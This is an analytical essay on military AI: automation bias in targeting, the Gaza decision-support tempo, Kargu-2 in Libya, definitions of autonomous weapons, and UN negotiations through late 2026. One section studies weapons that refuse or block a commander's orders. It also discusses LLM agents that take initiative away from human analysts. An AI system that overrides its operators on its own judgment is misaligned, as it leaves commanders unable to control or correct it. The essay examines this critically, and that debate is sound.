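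*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of a targeting system that a military actually uses. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. The aversion was strongest when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the machine's advice reduced the aversion, which is an improvement only if the advice is good.

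Both errors have killed people. Horowitz and Kahn write that Patriot missile units routinely relied on automated settings, and that failures in the batteries' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the output.

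We therefore cannot assume that soldiers will always approve what the screen proposes. But the rooftop soldier trusted his sight because it was so good, and Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

These experiments also leave out the volume of targets. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how decision support affects a person's response to each recommendation from how it increases the number of lawful targets an army can find and attack. In *When the War Machine Decides* (2024), a Carnegie Council podcast, the researcher Brianna Rosen told Holland Michel that Israel had attacked roughly 25,000 targets in the first two months of the war in Gaza, more than four times as many as in previous wars there. That is about 400 a day, and even if 99.9%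 of the 25,000 had been correctly identified, 25 would have been mistakes.

Rosen acknowledged that no outsider knew how much of the death toll was due to AI, and Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of Israeli officers having only seconds to review each target were probably wrong. Rosen also said that an army could use the time AI saves to review targets more carefully. Holland Michel asked whether AI could reduce civilian harm only if its users made that their primary goal. Rosen agreed and added that they would also have to apply what the United States and its allies had learned about civilian harm in more than 20 years of the war on terror.

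Tests could show which way a given army is using the time. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states should evaluate the model together with its data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work. A program that performs acceptably on a benchmark may perform very differently when a few people have to process thousands of its outputs.

### A weapon that refuses an order

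In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, a 2026 essay for the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, Holland Michel considered a weapon that blocks a person's order. This reverses the arrangement so far, in which the machine proposes and the person decides.

The essay defines refusal as a system rejecting or departing from an instruction in order to serve a higher goal. Chatbots already do this when someone asks how to make mustard gas. A weapon might also refuse to destroy a target because too many civilians are nearby.

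Many people would welcome a weapon that could refuse an order. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that it would object less if they could. Holland Michel thinks that people who ask for failsafes or self-destruct mechanisms are also endorsing refusal, perhaps without realising it.

The essay's central premise is that preventing someone from breaking the law is different from enabling that person to follow it. Complying with a law requires being able to choose whether to follow it. A weapon that blocks every unlawful order removes that choice, and the more closely its designers base its refusals on the law, the less the user has left to decide. Yet states widely expect human users to exercise legal judgement as a condition of using autonomous weapons lawfully. A blocked commander has done "some third thing",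 as yet unnamed, that is neither complying with the law nor breaking it.

The obvious reply is that the civilians are alive, and the result is what matters to people near the target. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, as Dakota Digital Academy summarises it, Ronald Arkin starts from how often human soldiers commit war crimes and asks only that machines do better than the average soldier. The legal scholar Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary human who sees accurately, reasons well and never acts out of anger or fear. Holland Michel accepts that the results of a machine's refusal might be indistinguishable from those of deliberate compliance.

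The legal position of a commander whose attack is blocked by a machine is also probably clear in some cases. A commander who knowingly orders an attack on civilians has tried to commit a war crime, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court covers attempts. A commander who makes an honest mistake may already have met the duty to choose means that spare civilians, because choosing a weapon that reliably refuses such mistaken orders is one way to meet it.

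Holland Michel's argument fits a third commander much better, one who stops checking, trusting the weapon to refuse any unlawful attack. When the weapon fires, this commander knows only that it did not refuse, and has not judged whether the attack is lawful. If the mechanism then fails to identify a school because of bad data, nobody has made the decision that the law requires. The essay's worry is rather abstract, but in practice it means that a refusal mechanism is useful as a second check and dangerous if it replaces the commander's own.

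The refusal mechanism must also recognise civilians correctly, using the same sensors and software that might have misidentified the target. An enemy who learns what triggers a refusal can imitate it, and a weapon that wrongly refuses to stop an attacker may get people on its own side killed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents a way to measure how often language models choose civilian and dual-use targets in simulated conflicts. Militaries would need similar evidence about a weapon before relying on it to refuse an attack.

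### The freedom not to fire

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) also want to protect human choice, but their concern is the choice not to attack a lawful target. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow IHL at least as well as people do. They object that although the law never obliges soldiers to attack lawful targets, an autonomous weapon might attack every one it finds.

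They borrow an example from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, but he did not feel like shooting him. The soldier was a lawful target, so even a weapon with a perfect mechanism for refusing unlawful attacks would not have refused to fire at him.

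As long as a person still gives each order, a weapon that only blocks unlawful orders leaves the commander free not to attack. The commander loses only the ability to do what the law forbids. By Shany and Shereshevsky's reasoning, that loss seems small. For Holland Michel it matters, because obeying a rule means little if the commander could not have broken it.

Shany and Shereshevsky allow two exceptions to their argument. Weapons that dramatically reduced suffering might justify giving up human choice, and engineers might one day program weapons to show more restraint than the law requires, though the two see few signs that states plan to do this. They also think their objection largely does not apply to decision support. A soldier who defers to an AI recommendation could still have rejected it, and the law holds soldiers responsible for choices they make under much heavier pressure, such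 as from their comrades.

Shany and Shereshevsky deliberately set aside whether the recommendation is accurate and whether anyone can check it, the questions that concern Holland Michel most. The soldier on the rooftop is free not to shoot, but he has no way to find out whether the figure in the window is a sniper or a child. His freedom may preserve the human character of the act, as they argue, but it does little to help him decide well.

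### When software decides what to ask

Since 2023 militaries have begun to deploy agents built on large language models, which can carry out a series of steps on their own. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that using these agents to combine data, analyse intelligence and manage battles poses a "unique and potentially unmitigable risk" to human judgment in the steps that lead to an attack. Earlier tools filtered sensor data or recognised targets, but Davidovic worries that agents move initiative and interpretation from people to software.

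In Holland Michel's truck scene, before the commander did anything, the system had sent a drone, advised an artillery unit to take aim and presented the truck's arrival as a reason to consider a strike. The commander still had the formal choice that satisfies Shany and Shereshevsky, but the software had framed the question as whether to strike, while another analyst might have asked first who lives on that block.

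"Potentially unmitigable" may be too pessimistic. An army could forbid agents to direct guns, or require an analyst to review the raw data before seeing an agent's conclusion, though either rule would lose some of the speed that agents provide. The experiments on automation bias offer limited help in judging how well such rules would work. Horowitz and Kahn's participants saw the aircraft and gave their own answer before receiving any advice, while a commander who works with agents may see only what the agents have selected.

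## International regulation from the Libya report to the 2026 Review Conference

An army can adopt such rules, but no treaty on autonomous weapons requires it to. In June 2021 Holland Michel urged states to agree on some answers within six months, after a UN report suggested that autonomous drones might already have hunted people in Libya.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020 the forces of Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. According to the panel, its users had programmed it to attack without needing a data link to an operator. Rešlová reprints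 the key paragraphs of the panel's report in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for the ICRC's online casebook.

This does not show that a machine chose and killed anyone. A drone that can attack without a link to its operator may still have one, and the panel attributed no particular death to a Kargu-2. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" follows a mention of the Pantsir air-defence systems used by Haftar's forces and seems to describe those systems, though The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, took it to describe the forces themselves. Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it even harder to trace a death to one weapon.

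In Defense One's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* (2021), Holland Michel wrote that it was "impossible to say" whether the world had crossed the threshold into autonomous warfare. If the drones could carry out every step of a strike and tell targets apart by features such as faces, as the manufacturer claimed, they would meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If they only locked on to a target and tracked it, they were closer to a heat-seeking missile. Holland Michel guessed that they fell somewhere in between, and expected many more weapons to do so.

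The article's subheading says it is time to settle the questions of definition, but Holland Michel writes in the text that a definition broad enough to cover these in-between weapons and still specific enough to mean something "could prove to be an elusive goal". Even without one, he wanted states to work out how rules might cover such weapons, how to certify that they are accurate and predictable, and how to prevent their worst uses right away.

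Any rule would also need a way to check who is breaking it. An autonomous drone looks just like a remotely controlled one, and taking it apart may not reveal what it can do. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate their AI's abilities, and an army that has broken the rules has reason to say that a person was in control.

### Three ways to define the weapon

Later in 2021, Spazian and colleagues listed three approaches to defining autonomous weapons, drawing on a 2017 UNIDIR study. They did not apply these approaches to Libya, but the Kargu-2 is a good test of all three.

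Under a technology-centred definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on the technology inside it. The Kargu-2 might count as autonomous even when a person steers it by hand, because its manufacturer advertises onboard machine learning software that can deal with vehicles and people. The Harpy might not count, because it only matches radar signals against a stored pattern.

A human-centred definition classifies a system by what people do while it operates. Under this definition, a Kargu-2 was supervised if an operator near Tripoli watched the video and could call off the dive, and autonomous if it had flown out of contact. The same drone could switch between the two in a single afternoon, and outsiders would need the operators' testimony or the flight logs to know which it was at a given time.

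The remaining approach classifies a weapon by the tasks it carries out by itself. If a soldier marked a truck and the drone followed it, the soldier selected the target, but if the drone searched the road and picked the truck, the drone selected it. The ICRC's definition takes this approach because it depends on who selects and attacks the target.

Defining autonomous weapons by the task they perform removes more of the grey zone than Holland Michel acknowledges in his article. He lists the ability to prioritise objectives, carry out complex tactics and decide according to legal principles among the usual marks of "true" lethal autonomy. The ICRC's definition requires none of these abilities, so a crude machine that picks its own targets is autonomous, and its crudeness probably makes it more dangerous. But no definition can establish what the drones in Libya did, and on this point Holland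 Michel's argument about verification holds up well.

Spazian and colleagues noted that states could combine the approaches. They might first settle the human role, then identify the tasks in which autonomy threatens it, and finally list the technical features to require or avoid.

### The two-tier proposal

In August 2021 the ICRC gave the GGE a proposal, also reprinted in Rešlová's case study, for states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate the rest. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. The bans would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to attack people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wanted limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also wanted them kept away from civilians and supervised by someone able to switch them off. The ICRC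 believed that its proposal matched what armies were already doing.

Predictability and understandability had been research topics. The first ban would make them conditions for owning a weapon, although nobody had yet settled how to measure either.

Holland Michel's six months ended at the CCW's review conference in December 2021. States agreed there to continue the GGE in 2022, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

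### Ukraine in 2022

In late June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Holland Michel told the Carnegie Council that loitering munitions were playing a fairly limited part in the war. With some of them, a soldier clicks on a target in the video feed and the munition steers itself there. That does not meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and Holland Michel knew of no hard evidence that any weapon used in Ukraine met it.

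Holland Michel also warned against judging a technology's effect by the attention it receives. Ukrainians had written a song about the Bayraktar, a Turkish drone, and the Kyiv zoo had named an animal after it, while ordinary artillery drew no such enthusiasm. Ukraine said it had run some 14,000 or 15,000 facial recognition searches, mainly to identify dead and captured soldiers, but there was little data on the results.

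Holland Michel added that opponents always adapt, for instance by jamming drones. This was a reason to doubt that any new weapon would decide the war. Jamming also gave both armies a reason to want drones that keep working without a link to the operator, the capability the panel had described in Libya.

### What the GGE recommended in 2023

In May 2023 the GGE agreed on its first recommendations for limits, which were not binding. The main one rules out the use of any autonomous weapon that cannot be used in line with IHL. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) rightly called this circular, since IHL already forbids using a weapon that cannot be used lawfully. The group also recommended training for operators and limits on targets, duration, area and scale, but only "where necessary".

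The chair's draft had gone further. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023), the draft defined autonomous weapons by what they do and required them to be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. Most delegations supported that requirement, but the final text left it out. Stop Killer Robots complained in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* that the group had recognised the need for control without specifying what control requires.

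Holland Michel (2023) took a milder view in MIT Technology Review, singling out the recommended limits on time, area and scale. The recommendation was non-binding, "but it was at least an acknowledgment" that a person must play some part in the immediate process leading up to a killing. This is a little generous, because a limit on area doesn't require a person to take part in the decision to fire. But it does keep an attack small enough for a commander to judge beforehand, which is what Richard Moyes had asked for in 2016, and for that reason the recommendation was worth having.

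The Carnegie Council dates the article to 16 August 2023. It contains Holland Michel's latest identifiable comment on the UN rules, but does not indicate Holland Michel's opinion of later texts.

### From the General Assembly to the 2026 text

Article 36 had urged governments to take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against and 15 abstentions. The resolution mentioned the two-tier approach and arranged further consultations in New York. Such resolutions are not binding, so a government could vote for this one without wanting a treaty.

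Meanwhile the GGE was now tasked with formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft from session to session. In 2024 Russia objected that it was premature to speak of prohibitions and restrictions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates argued in September 2025 over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase combines "judgment", the American term, with "control", the term most other states prefer, and "context-appropriate" lets each government decide how much of either a situation needs.

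At that session Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that took that view (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). That count is a better measure of support for a treaty than the 166 votes in New York. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) called the latest draft's definition workable and asked states not to weaken it.

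The GGE adopted its text in early September 2026. The Washington Post reconstructed the last day from documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to Tan (2026), who summarized the Post's report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of several provisions in a closed meeting. These had required systems to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, users to consider ethics, and people to review targets identified by AI before a strike. Each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. China has an interest in how this story is told, but South Korean and Indian outlets gave the same account of the Post's report. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, put the revisions in the final 15 hours,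 and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports that the clause on human review was removed.

For the second time in three years, the GGE removed predictability from a draft. The loss of the clause on human review may matter more, because it covered targets that software finds and a person approves, which is how most military AI is used on the battlefield today.

The United States probably objected less to the content than to making an international commitment. According to Tan, the Pentagon's own 2023 directive contains provisions similar to those the diplomats struck out. However, President Trump ordered a revision of that directive in June 2026, and the government had not published the new version by late September.

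Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the adopted text understated the progress but was still enough of a basis for negotiating a treaty. The CCW's next review conference, in November, would decide whether to begin negotiations.

### The killings near Bakhmut

Shortly before it met, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, described an attack in eastern Ukraine two years earlier. A swarm of ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in this way. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said, referring to the selected area.

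This is better evidence than anything from Libya, because it comes from someone on the side that launched the drones. But it is also a manufacturer's claim about a product, which Holland Michel had advised readers to distrust. If the account is right, the definitions of an autonomous weapon that lead to different conclusions about the Kargu-2 lead to the same one here, because the drones used AI, nobody intervened after launch, and the drones selected and attacked the targets themselves.

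In August 2023, about a year before the Bakhmut attack, Holland Michel had written that weapons which fully displace human decisions had "(likely) yet to see real-world use". In 2021 Holland Michel had predicted that the first to use such weapons would not be the rich, cautious states leading their development, but those willing to try highly imperfect ones with little concern for the harm to others. Ukraine fits the first part of that prediction but fits the second poorly, since the drones struck a field at the front and not a town.

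Under existing law, whether the attack was lawful depends on who was in the field and what the attackers knew. Whoever chose the field may have known that only enemy soldiers were in it, in which case one human judgement could cover the whole strike. But a swarm that kills everything in an area will also kill a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous attacks against people would make the strike illegal whatever the facts.

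Castellanos-Jankiewicz also cites the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes the weapon as a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip. A chip can steer a drone towards a target that a person has picked, so this detail alone doesn't make the case comparable to the one in Bakhmut.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

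The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The fullest account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who openly wants a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted it within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, names seven that led this push: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

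By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain. During the night the majority gave up the protocol for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The conference ended with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is still undecided. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will run until 2028.

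Løvold's title blames both powers, but the evidence against them differs. Russia made the final refusals that blocked negotiations, and its head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. According to Løvold, the United States helped to weaken the text during the week and was one of the two states the majority was trying to win over.

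The wording of the new mandate goes further than that of the old one, which called only for *elements* of an instrument, but either country can still stop the work at any point before 2028.

### Would a treaty help?

Opponents of a treaty can point out that IHL already applies in full, as every state in the GGE accepts. Some also compare machines with real soldiers instead of ideal ones, as Ronald Arkin and Heller do. If machines could follow the law better than people do, armies might have a duty to use them, as the UN investigator Christof Heyns noted in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. On that view, a ban on autonomous attacks against people would lead to more deaths.

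The argument is sound within its limits, but it depends on test results that nobody has published. It also doesn't apply to most of what the ICRC proposes, because limits on where and for how long a weapon may search for targets would still let an army use a machine that had proved better than people within those limits.

Existing law also leaves many questions unanswered. The ICRC complained in 2023 that the GGE's main recommendation gave no guidance on which weapons are incapable of lawful use. A treaty could supply that guidance and also forbid things that IHL permits, such as a strike by autonomous drones on a field full of enemy soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty to close the gap in enforcement when no person was in control.

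Another criticism is that the talks have moved away from how armies use AI. Holland Michel made a similar point in 2023, writing that software that only guides a person's actions raises trickier and more urgent questions than the "well-covered wrangles over killer robots". A treaty on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not cover the Maven Smart System. This is a good reason to want further rules, but not to give up on such a treaty.

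Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Governments dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on landmines did this in 1997, when they negotiated a separate ban that the United States, Russia and China have never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could be strict and negotiated quickly, but the countries that weakened the GGE's text would probably not join it.

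The call for such rules has meanwhile narrowed to the most contested point, autonomous weapons that target people. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the organisation's law and policy blog on 3 December, argues for a specific ban on them. Such a ban would be easier to state than a rule about predictability but not much easier to enforce, because investigators examining a drone's wreckage would still have to find out whether a person had picked the target.
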